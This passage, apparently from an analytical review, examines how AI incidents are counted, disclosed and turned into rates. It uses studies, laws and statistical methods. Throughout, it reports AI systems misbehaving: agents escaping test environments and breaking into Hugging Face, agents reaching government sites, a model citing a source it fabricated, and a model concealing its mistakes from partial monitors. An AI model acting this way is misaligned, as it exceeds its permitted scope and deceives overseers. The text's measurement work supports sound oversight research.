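For example, in November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* treats this incident as covered because filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. Under Chincholikar and Chawla's rule, a general warning wouldn't count as disclosure of the event. They found general language about AI risks for 278 of their 307 incidents, but it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84.

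The two studies' figures are much closer when they measure the same thing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the company itself reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Chincholikar and Chawla's figure for specific disclosure is 1.3 per cent.

The matching rule also affects how to read the main trend in *Whose Risks Count?*. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. This fall may overstate how much more open companies have become, because once a company has warned that its AI may produce false information, every later incident of that type counts as disclosed, even if the company never mentions it. Companies added general warnings about AI to their filings over roughly the same period. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent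 in 2025.

The undisclosed share fell because disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while undisclosed incidents stayed at about 25 to 35. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to name the technology, product or harm involved. Companies have become much more likely to warn about AI, but there is little sign that this is also true of reporting what their AI did.

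Even general warnings are uneven. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as false information and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. This makes sense if companies disclose risks that might cost them money, since someone injured by a car can sue but the public usually can't sue over misleading search results. Anyone who used these filings to identify the main dangers of AI would greatly underestimate its harms to society.

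Neither study shows that a company broke the law, because an incident can be serious for the victim and still immaterial to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. Both also leave out private companies. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company with SEC filings except Alphabet.

### Incidents that users post online

Researchers can also look for incidents on social media, without relying on companies or newspapers to report them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched posts on X for AI misbehaviour. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a system's users or developers don't share. The paper's count is broader than its title suggests because it includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

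They searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They then narrowed the results in three steps.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
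| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and that a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an ordinary error. Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. They agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This agreement is respectable, but 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter threshold would have removed nearly three-quarters of them.

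The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two other trends to check whether people might simply have been paying more attention. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of only 1.3. Among posts that passed the first screening, the share counted as incidents roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

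The comparisons are good evidence that general chatter about AI doesn't explain the whole increase. But they measure how much people talk about AI, whereas the inclusion probability depends on the chance that a user who sees an agent misbehave will post convincing evidence of it. That chance could rise quickly if, for example, users learned from a few viral posts that screenshots of misbehaving agents attract attention.

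The use of agents was also growing, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a series of releases during the period, including OpenClaw and several new coding models. If use had tripled over the five months and users had become 1.6 times as likely to post evidence when something went wrong, the count would have risen by a factor of 4.8 without any change in how often an agent misbehaved. Nobody knows the real figures, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models could all have contributed to the rise.

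Individual cases are also less certain than the total might suggest. Only one incident received the highest score, an 8: the blog post attacking a matplotlib maintainer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the agent's own misaligned strategy explains the incident better than malicious prompting does, but Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that the agent acted autonomously. A language model scoring posts one at a time can't resolve disputes like this. It also can't always detect a faked screenshot, although the scoring instructions told it to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims.

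Despite these problems, the study shows how much the older databases miss. AIID contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, probably because a deleted folder or a false claim to have saved a file rarely makes the news. But X's users include many software developers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are likely to be overrepresented and systems used in hospitals or schools underrepresented. People whose employers forbid them to share transcripts will be missing too.

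### Voluntary reporting and delays

Users can post only about misbehaviour they see. When an agent misbehaves during training or an internal test, the developer may be the only one who knows, so a public count depends on *disclosure selection*, the process that determines which known incidents become public.

Developers have reasons to stay silent about incidents, including lawsuits, regulators' attention and the risk of losing customers. They also have reasons to publish, such as warning other developers, influencing legislation or getting their own account out first. These reasons favour some incidents over others, so the incidents developers volunteer are unlikely to be a representative sample.

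On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave. According to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, the framework covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, among other things. An incident can qualify even if it harmed no one and isn't part of a pattern, and it can occur at any stage from development to public use.

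This threshold is much lower than the one most databases apply. It should reduce selective disclosure if OpenAI follows it consistently, although outsiders have no obvious way to check that OpenAI reports everything that qualifies.

OpenAI published six cases with the announcement, none with significant consequences. In one, a model answering a question during development created its own source on the internet and then cited it. In another, a model suggested ways to fabricate data it hadn't found or to conceal its errors. Both cases dated from May.

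Long delays like this were common in 2026, though they varied a lot.

| What became public | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, announced by Hugging Face | Ended 13 July | 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that intrusion, announced by OpenAI | Ended 13 July | 21 July | 8 days |
| The earliest incident in Anthropic's first report | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
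| Two of OpenAI's six cases | May | 16 September | 3½ to 4½ months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | 9 September | More than 7 months |

The victim was the quickest to publish, perhaps partly because a company whose systems have just been broken into knows that something has happened, whereas a developer may have to find one bad run among millions. A long gap doesn't necessarily mean that a company was hiding something. Anthropic learned of its fourth incident only in August, so most of the seven months was a delay in detection.

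Publishing incidents late or in batches distorts trends, and the distortion depends on which date a chart uses. If it uses the publication date, OpenAI's six cases appear as a sudden burst of misbehaviour in mid-September. If it uses the event date, the burst disappears, but the most recent months show too few incidents because some are still unpublished. Suppose ten incidents occur every month, and developers publish five immediately and the other five four months later. At the end of September, a chart by event date would show ten incidents for each month up to May and five for each month from June onwards. Readers might credit a new safety measure with halving the number of incidents, even though the monthly number had stayed the same.

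### Legal duties to report

Laws could make disclosure less selective, but the existing ones do little to improve public incident counts. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report them to the EU's AI Office, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. But the authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

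The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For now, the duty on general-purpose models is probably the one that matters.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. It doesn't require public disclosure of the incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents.

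These laws may help regulators a great deal, because regulators can investigate confidential reports and companies may be more candid with them than with the press. But an incident that a developer reports only to the AI Office is recorded without being made public, so it never appears in AIID or the OECD's monitor. The laws also wouldn't cover many minor cases. The case of OpenAI's model citing its own document, for instance, would probably not have qualified as a serious incident in the EU or a reportable one in California.

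Listed companies in the US must publicly disclose material cyber incidents in a dedicated part of an SEC form, but Chincholikar and Chawla note that AI incidents had no equivalent requirement during the years they studied. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of insurers and AI researchers, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's cyber rules. It also proposes a voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents in general, modelled on the system NASA runs for aviation.

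Anonymity would remove much of the embarrassment that discourages reporting, but readers then couldn't compare developers, and the total still wouldn't be reliable. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns that the voluntary reports in its system can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur.

### Whether openness makes a developer look worse

Developers sometimes have reason to fear that disclosing incidents will count against them. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one publishes 40 while the other publishes 5, the more open one appears eight times as bad.

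METR's collection of agent incidents includes seven times as many cases from Anthropic's public documents as from OpenAI's, because Anthropic had published more cases of the kind METR was looking for. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry.

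Selective disclosure biases incident counts much less when the evidence comes from outside the company. Companies themselves reported only 1.7 per cent of the incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, so a company that left every incident out of its filings would have looked almost the same in that dataset. A company's openness affects the count most for incidents in internal tests and training.

Whether an open developer looks worse also depends on the measure. Suppose two developers each have 10 harmful incidents, all of which reach the press, and 40 harmless failures in testing. One publishes its harmless failures and the other doesn't.

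| Measure | Developer that publishes test failures | Developer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Public incidents | 50 | 10 |
| Share that caused harm | 20 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Harmful incidents that the press reported | 10 | 10 |

The two developers have identical records, but the open one looks five times worse by the first measure and five times better by the second. Only the third measure correctly shows them as equal, because it uses incidents that would have become public whether or not the developer disclosed them. Even this measure would be biased if journalists followed one company more closely than the other.

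It is less clear that looking worse in a database harms a developer much. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. The study concerns general warnings to investors rather than reports of specific failures, so it is only indirect evidence that reporting incidents does little harm to a developer. Staying silent is also risky, because outsiders may find the incident anyway, as they did when they traced OpenAI's agents to websites the company hadn't mentioned.

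There is also some evidence that publicity improves safety. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Every operator with such filings faced the same requirement, so none looked worse merely for being more honest.

AI developers have no common reporting requirement. A developer with the same six cases as OpenAI but a policy of publishing only incidents with significant consequences would have reported none. Anyone comparing the two would need to know each company's reporting rule as well as its count.

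## Why the true rate of AI incidents is hard to know

If every developer published every incident it knew about, the total still wouldn't show how risky AI systems are. Fifty incidents in 1,000 runs would be alarming, but fifty in a billion might not be. A rate divides the number of events by the *exposure*, meaning the number of opportunities for such an event to occur:

rate = events ÷ exposure

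*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives several reasons why reported AI harms might double in a year: the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more failures, or use of AI may have doubled. Only exposure data can separate the last explanation from the others, but there is no agreed way to count either events or exposure.

### What counts as one event

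About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Lemieux and Abouzeid count a coordinated set of agents as one incident, so the attack adds one to their total of 18. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges air accident records from many countries and counts each aircraft's involvement separately, so a collision between two planes counts as two. The attack would count as about 700 events under that rule. Counting the actions that Hugging Face recovered from its logs would give about 17,600.

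The best unit to count depends on the question. Hugging Face's insurer would probably count one break-in. A developer that wants to know how readily its agents join an attack needs to count the 700 agents that joined and those that could have joined but didn't. But the 700 had read the same message board and influenced one another, so their choices contain much less information than those of 700 agents working alone.

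### What to divide by

Exposure could be measured in runs, users, hours or decisions. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of AI agents and found 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. Rates in different units can't be compared directly. An agent that misbehaves once per 1,000 tool calls does so about once per run if each run takes 1,000 calls, but about once every 20 runs if each takes 50.

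Health care has the same problem. Santoro describes three possible denominators for harm to patients. The table applies them to an invented hospital where AI advice contributed to harm in 12 cases in a month.

| Denominator | Number in the month (invented) | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the AI system, whether or not anyone saw them | 2,400,000 | 5 per million |
| Clinical decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 60,000 | 2 per 10,000 |
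| Patient encounters in which an AI system was active | 8,000 | 15 per 10,000 |

Suppose a second hospital has the same number of patients and the same 12 cases, but its software updates each patient's risk score twice as often. Its rate per output would be half as high, although its patients are no safer. The rate per encounter avoids this problem, but it gives an encounter in which AI played a trivial part the same weight as one in which AI determined the diagnosis. Santoro thinks better record-keeping could make the rate per decision measurable. Even then, hospitals would need to compare AI-assisted care with unassisted care to find out whether AI had caused the harm.

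The apparent rate of incidents can depend heavily on how many transcripts are searched, as Anthropic's reviews of its own records show. In July 2026 it reported finding six runs that had reached real organisations in about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 23,500. By September it had found seven in about 481 million, or one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the second search covered far more material. Many of the extra transcripts presumably came from tasks that gave the model little opportunity to break into anything, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model breaks in when it has the opportunity.

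### Who holds the exposure data

Driverless cars are the main exception. US companies have to report crashes, and the number of miles driven is available too, so regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies.

For most other uses of AI, outsiders can't find out the exposure. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that doesn't measure how many hiring decisions AI influenced. Employers don't have to disclose that number, vendors don't report volumes, and no regulator keeps a count. For deepfakes, it isn't even clear whether to count the files, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do harm.

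The company that runs the model behind AI agents can count their runs and tool calls, but its customers know more about what the agents were doing and how much depended on it. A victim of an attack usually has none of this information, which is one reason AISI's report on its 122 test runs was so unusual. For models that anyone can download, nobody has complete figures.

### The dark figure

Criminologists call the crimes missing from official records the *dark figure*, and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the idea to AI incidents. They cite a 1967 article by the sociologists Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss, who worked on some of the first large surveys of crime victims. Before those surveys, most knowledge of US crime rates came from the police, who could count only the crimes they knew about.

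Victim surveys asked a sample of people whether anyone had robbed, attacked or burgled them, and counted crimes they had never reported. One national survey of about 10,000 households found roughly twice as much crime as the police figures implied. It could detect unreported crimes because a victim's chance of being interviewed didn't depend on whether they had called the police. The US government has run regular victim surveys since the 1970s.

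Researchers could similarly survey a random sample of people who use AI agents, asking whether an agent had deleted their files or ignored an instruction in the past month, and how many hours they had used agents. This would measure incidents and exposure in the same people, and would be considerably better than searching social media for complaints.

Victims can only report what they have noticed. Job applicants whom an AI system unfairly rejected may not know it, and organisations can also be unaware of incidents that affect them. According to Bouke, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the incident became public on 24 September. A survey of Australian agencies in July would probably have missed it.

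Even victims who know about an intrusion may underestimate its extent. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding method.

### Gaps in monitoring

When an agent misbehaves during training or testing, there may be no victim to notice, so detection depends largely on the developer's own monitors. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that these monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases. In one of those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was writing itself instructions to conceal its mistakes, and a monitor caught this six weeks later. Anthropic doesn't monitor all of its internal use either.

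OpenAI has since expanded its system to cover all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) and all evaluations of its most advanced models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so the replay doesn't show what share of unfamiliar incidents the system would catch.

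OpenAI is still searching its old logs. It says it has 50 petabytes of records to review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. On 29 September the review found that in June agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public data on bushfires. It was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had to notify. Antipov's *50 петабайт улик* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 5 October and that the number could still grow. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Sam Altman admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

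On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The number comes from unnamed sources, and Asianet Newsable only repeats it, so it is uncorroborated. It includes unsuccessful attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. In a September search, Anthropic found only four incidents it considered severe, but this doesn't contradict Axios, whose sources used a much lower threshold.

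The rate is also hard to estimate from Axios' figure, because its sources put the number of test runs only at hundreds of thousands or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 5 per cent of 400,000 runs but 0.5 per cent of four million.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and two incident databases could serve as the two catches.

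Suppose one list has 50 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear in both. The first list contains half of the incidents in the second, so it probably contains about half of all incidents. That implies a total of 100:

50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

Allowing for chance, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 76 to 121.

This assumes that an incident in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Suppose that both lists depend on the press, and that the press never covered another 400 incidents. The true total is 500, but the calculation still gives 100, because it estimates only how many incidents the press covered. Two independent samples of the same sizes, drawn from all 500, would have shared about four incidents rather than 20. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because it allows only for chance.

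The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if one list relied on the English-language press and the other on the Japanese press, because they would share few incidents. It would also happen if editors failed to recognise duplicates. If they spotted only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 200.

The existing AI databases are poorly suited to this method because they draw heavily on the press or on one another. Kolomiiets had a similar problem with aviation. The original plan was to check the corpus against two global accident lists, but the corpus now includes both. Statistical models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but they can't make a list independent of a dataset that contains it.

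A developer's logs and the scan records that Transluce used would be a better pair, because neither depends on the press. They still wouldn't be fully independent, since an agent that contacts hundreds of websites is more likely to appear in both than one that contacts a single site.

### Auditing a random sample

A developer could instead carefully check a random sample of its runs. Suppose it checks 20 per cent of its runs with a monitor that catches half of the incidents in those runs, and finds one incident. Each incident had a 10 per cent chance of being found (0.2 × 0.5), so the best estimate of the total is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

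However, one discovery is very little evidence, and the 95 per cent interval runs from one incident to about 53. Even if the audit had found nothing, there could easily have been 20 incidents, since an audit like this would miss all 20 about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

The estimate also depends on the monitor's catch rate. If the monitor catches only a tenth of incidents, one discovery implies about 50 rather than 10. Developers can measure the catch rate by hiding known incidents among ordinary runs, as OpenAI did on a small scale with its replay. But known incidents may be easier to spot than new ones, in which case the test would overstate the catch rate.

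A random sample of runs is much more useful for estimating the total number of incidents than a larger sample that somebody selected. A company that monitors 20 per cent of its runs can multiply the number of incidents it finds by five, but only if it chose those runs at random. If it monitored the runs it considered most dangerous, the estimate would be too high. If it left out some kinds of run altogether, the monitoring would provide no information about them.

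A large sample with no incidents may not rule out a worrying rate. If 1 per cent of runs went wrong, a random sample of 300 runs would contain no incidents about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero incidents in 300 runs are therefore compatible with a rate close to 1 per cent, even if the monitor is perfect. Kolomiiets applies similar reasoning to the software that merges duplicate records. A check of 60 merges found no errors, but the error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, or 205 of the 3,441 merges.

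### Bounds that need few assumptions

Researchers can also work out the range of answers that the missing incidents would allow, without knowing why those incidents are missing. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends it for dealing with selection bias in incident databases.

The two lists in the capture-recapture example contain 70 different incidents, because 20 of the 90 entries are duplicates. If every entry is genuine, the true total is at least 70. Setting a useful upper limit requires an assumption about what share of incidents is missing from both lists. The total could be as high as 140 if up to half are missing, and as high as 700 if up to 90 per cent are.

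The same approach works for shares. In the Agent Incident Registry, 24 per cent of the 336 records in which an AI system itself took the action involved realised harm. The missing incidents could all have been harmless, or they could all have caused harm. If *m* is the share of incidents that are missing, the true share with realised harm must lie between

0.24 × (1 − *m*) and 0.24 × (1 − *m*) + *m*

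| Share of incidents missing from the registry | Possible share with realised harm |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 22 to 32 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 12 to 62 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2 to 92 per cent |

Such wide ranges show how much a conclusion depends on the missing cases. For example, 8 per cent of the registry's records about assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. If just under a third of the incidents in each group were missing, the two ranges would begin to overlap, and assistants could have the higher share. In practice far more than a third are probably missing, so anyone comparing the two groups has to assume something about the missing incidents.

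### Inferring differences from reports

Comparing groups is sometimes possible even when the total number of incidents is unknown. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) studies databases where people report bad experiences with one system, such as software that decides on loans, to find out whether the system harms some groups more than others.

Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of loan applicants and 35 per cent of the people who complain. It is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. This could mean that it suffers more harm or that its members are more likely to complain when harmed. The relative risk, meaning the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, is

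(share of reports ÷ share of population) ÷ (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

If the group files at most 25 per cent more reports per harm than average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers at least 40 per cent more harm than average. But if it files 75 per cent more reports per harm, the same complaints are consistent with no difference in risk.

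Nobody can learn the reporting tendency from the reports alone. The method helps by reducing the problem to one number that people can debate and perhaps measure with a survey. Dai and colleagues also repeat the test as new reports arrive, so it can flag a problem early. They tried it on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, and in both cases it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed this.

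Estimating the rate requires stronger assumptions. In one of their examples, a group's share of reports is 1.5 times its share of the population. People in the group who weren't harmed report as often as the average person, and those who were harmed report twice as often. The group's rate of harm would then be at least (1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1), or 50 per cent. If those who were harmed report three times as often, the minimum falls to 25 per cent.

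The method also requires a known population of users, so Dai and colleagues exclude accident catalogues such as AIID. A developer could use the method on complaints about its own chatbot, because it knows how many conversations take place in each language or country.

### Attempts and outcomes

Suppose two companies report that 5 per cent of their agents' runs ended in an action outside the permitted scope. One may have a well-behaved agent in a badly secured environment, and the other an agent that constantly tries to get out of a well-secured one. Bouke separates the two by treating a run as a series of attempts. On each attempt, an agent may complete its task, stop safely, escape (take an action that has an effect outside its scope) or carry on. The chance that an attempt ends in escape is

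*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed.

For example, suppose an agent has an impossible task. On each attempt it has a 10 per cent chance of trying something out of scope and a 5 per cent chance of stopping safely. A weak environment lets half of the out-of-scope actions succeed, so *e* is 5 per cent. A stronger one lets a tenth succeed, so *e* is 1 per cent. If these chances stay constant, the probability of escape within *K* attempts is

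(*e* ÷ *h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>)

where *h* is the chance that an attempt ends the run, here by escape or a safe stop. Over ten attempts, the agent escapes in about 33 per cent of runs in the weak environment and 8 per cent in the strong one. With no limit on attempts, the figures rise to 50 and 17 per cent. A rate measured over ten attempts therefore doesn't apply to an agent that gets 100.

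The chance of an escape also depends on the number of agents. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents escapes is about 50 per cent. Agents that share a model, a task or a message board aren't independent, so the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 70 per cent.

Two of the studies in Bouke's audit show why attempts are worth recording. In one, a model tried prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In the other, a model tried them in 23 of 25 runs (92 per cent) and succeeded in three (12 per cent). Counting only successes would make the second model look much better behaved. The second environment blocked a larger share of attempts, but the tasks were different, so the figures don't show which model is worse.

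Few evaluations record this much. Of the 102 that Bouke audited, 87 measured out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's rules, but only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, some of them only partly. Seventy-nine didn't separate running out of attempts from other failures, so nobody can tell how many agents might have gone on to escape. Twenty-six released at least some step-by-step records, but none of these contained everything needed for the model.

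Bouke also audited 22 incident reports and found that the environment had let an out-of-scope action succeed in 20 of them. Nineteen involved an unintended or unrestricted route to the internet. He concludes that loss of control often results from persistent agents in permissive environments. This conclusion is plausible, but blocked attempts rarely become incident reports, so the audit is weak evidence of how often environments block out-of-scope actions. In nine reports, it was also unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within its permitted scope.

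To estimate these probabilities, logs would have to record:

- which model, task and group of agents each run belonged to
- whether the task was possible within the permitted scope
- how many attempts the agent was allowed, and whether it knew
- the result of every attempt, including blocked ones
- any attempt to stop, and whether the software let the agent do so
- any intervention by a monitor.

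Even with such logs, *a* could vary for the same model. An agent may try more out-of-scope actions after one works, or fewer after the environment blocks one.

Srivastava and Sah make a similar distinction between failures and harm. In their example, two lenders each use an AI system that makes mistakes in 3 per cent of 1,000 applications a month. At the first lender, 85 per cent of the mistakes take effect, causing about 25 incidents a month. At the second, human reviewers catch 85 per cent of the mistakes, leaving four or five incidents. A database of incidents would make the second lender's model look much better, but recording near misses as well would show that the models are equally accurate.

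### How aviation and medicine use voluntary reports

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and hazards, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. The reports can't show how common a problem is, but they set a minimum for how often it happened. If 800 genuine reports describe separate cases of planes straying from their assigned altitude, it happened at least 800 times.

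Changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret too. Kolomiiets cites a study of US commercial aviation in which a rise in accidents tended to precede a rise in voluntary reports. In interviews, pilots operating in Greece gave fear of blame and of damage to their careers as reasons not to report. A new safety campaign could therefore increase the number of reports while making flying safer.

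Researchers can calculate the risk of death per passenger boarding because fatal airline accidents are hard to hide and other organisations count the passengers. Few AI incidents are as conspicuous as a plane crash, and for most AI systems nobody publishes the equivalent of passenger numbers.

Drug regulators also collect voluntary reports, from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that its database can't show how often a side effect occurs, because many cases go unreported and the database doesn't contain the number of people taking each drug. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported.

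Regulators still use these reports to spot problems. Suppose liver damage accounts for 5 per cent of the reports about one drug but 1 per cent of those about all other drugs. That fivefold difference is a reason to investigate, usually with medical records that include patients who had no side effects. It doesn't measure risk, because a newspaper story about liver damage could have prompted the extra reports.

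Researchers could use the same two steps with AI incident databases. If deleted files made up an unusually large share of reports about one coding agent, researchers could then examine a random sample of its runs, though at present they would normally need the developer's permission.

### What mandatory reporting would change

A legal duty to report would help most with incidents that companies know about but would prefer not to disclose. It could also impose one definition of an incident, so that one company doesn't count a swarm of agents as a single incident while another counts each agent separately. Regulators could also require exposure data, as they do for driverless cars. Existing duties are narrower, and the reports often stay confidential.

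Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even if the law requires reporting. A badly designed reporting law could also discourage companies from looking, because those with the best monitoring would have the most to report. If two developers each have 50 incidents, and one monitors every run while the other monitors a random fifth, the first might report 50 and the second 10. Regulators could correct for this if developers also had to disclose how many runs they had monitored, how they had chosen them and how many planted incidents their monitors had caught. They could then estimate that the second developer had about 50 incidents.
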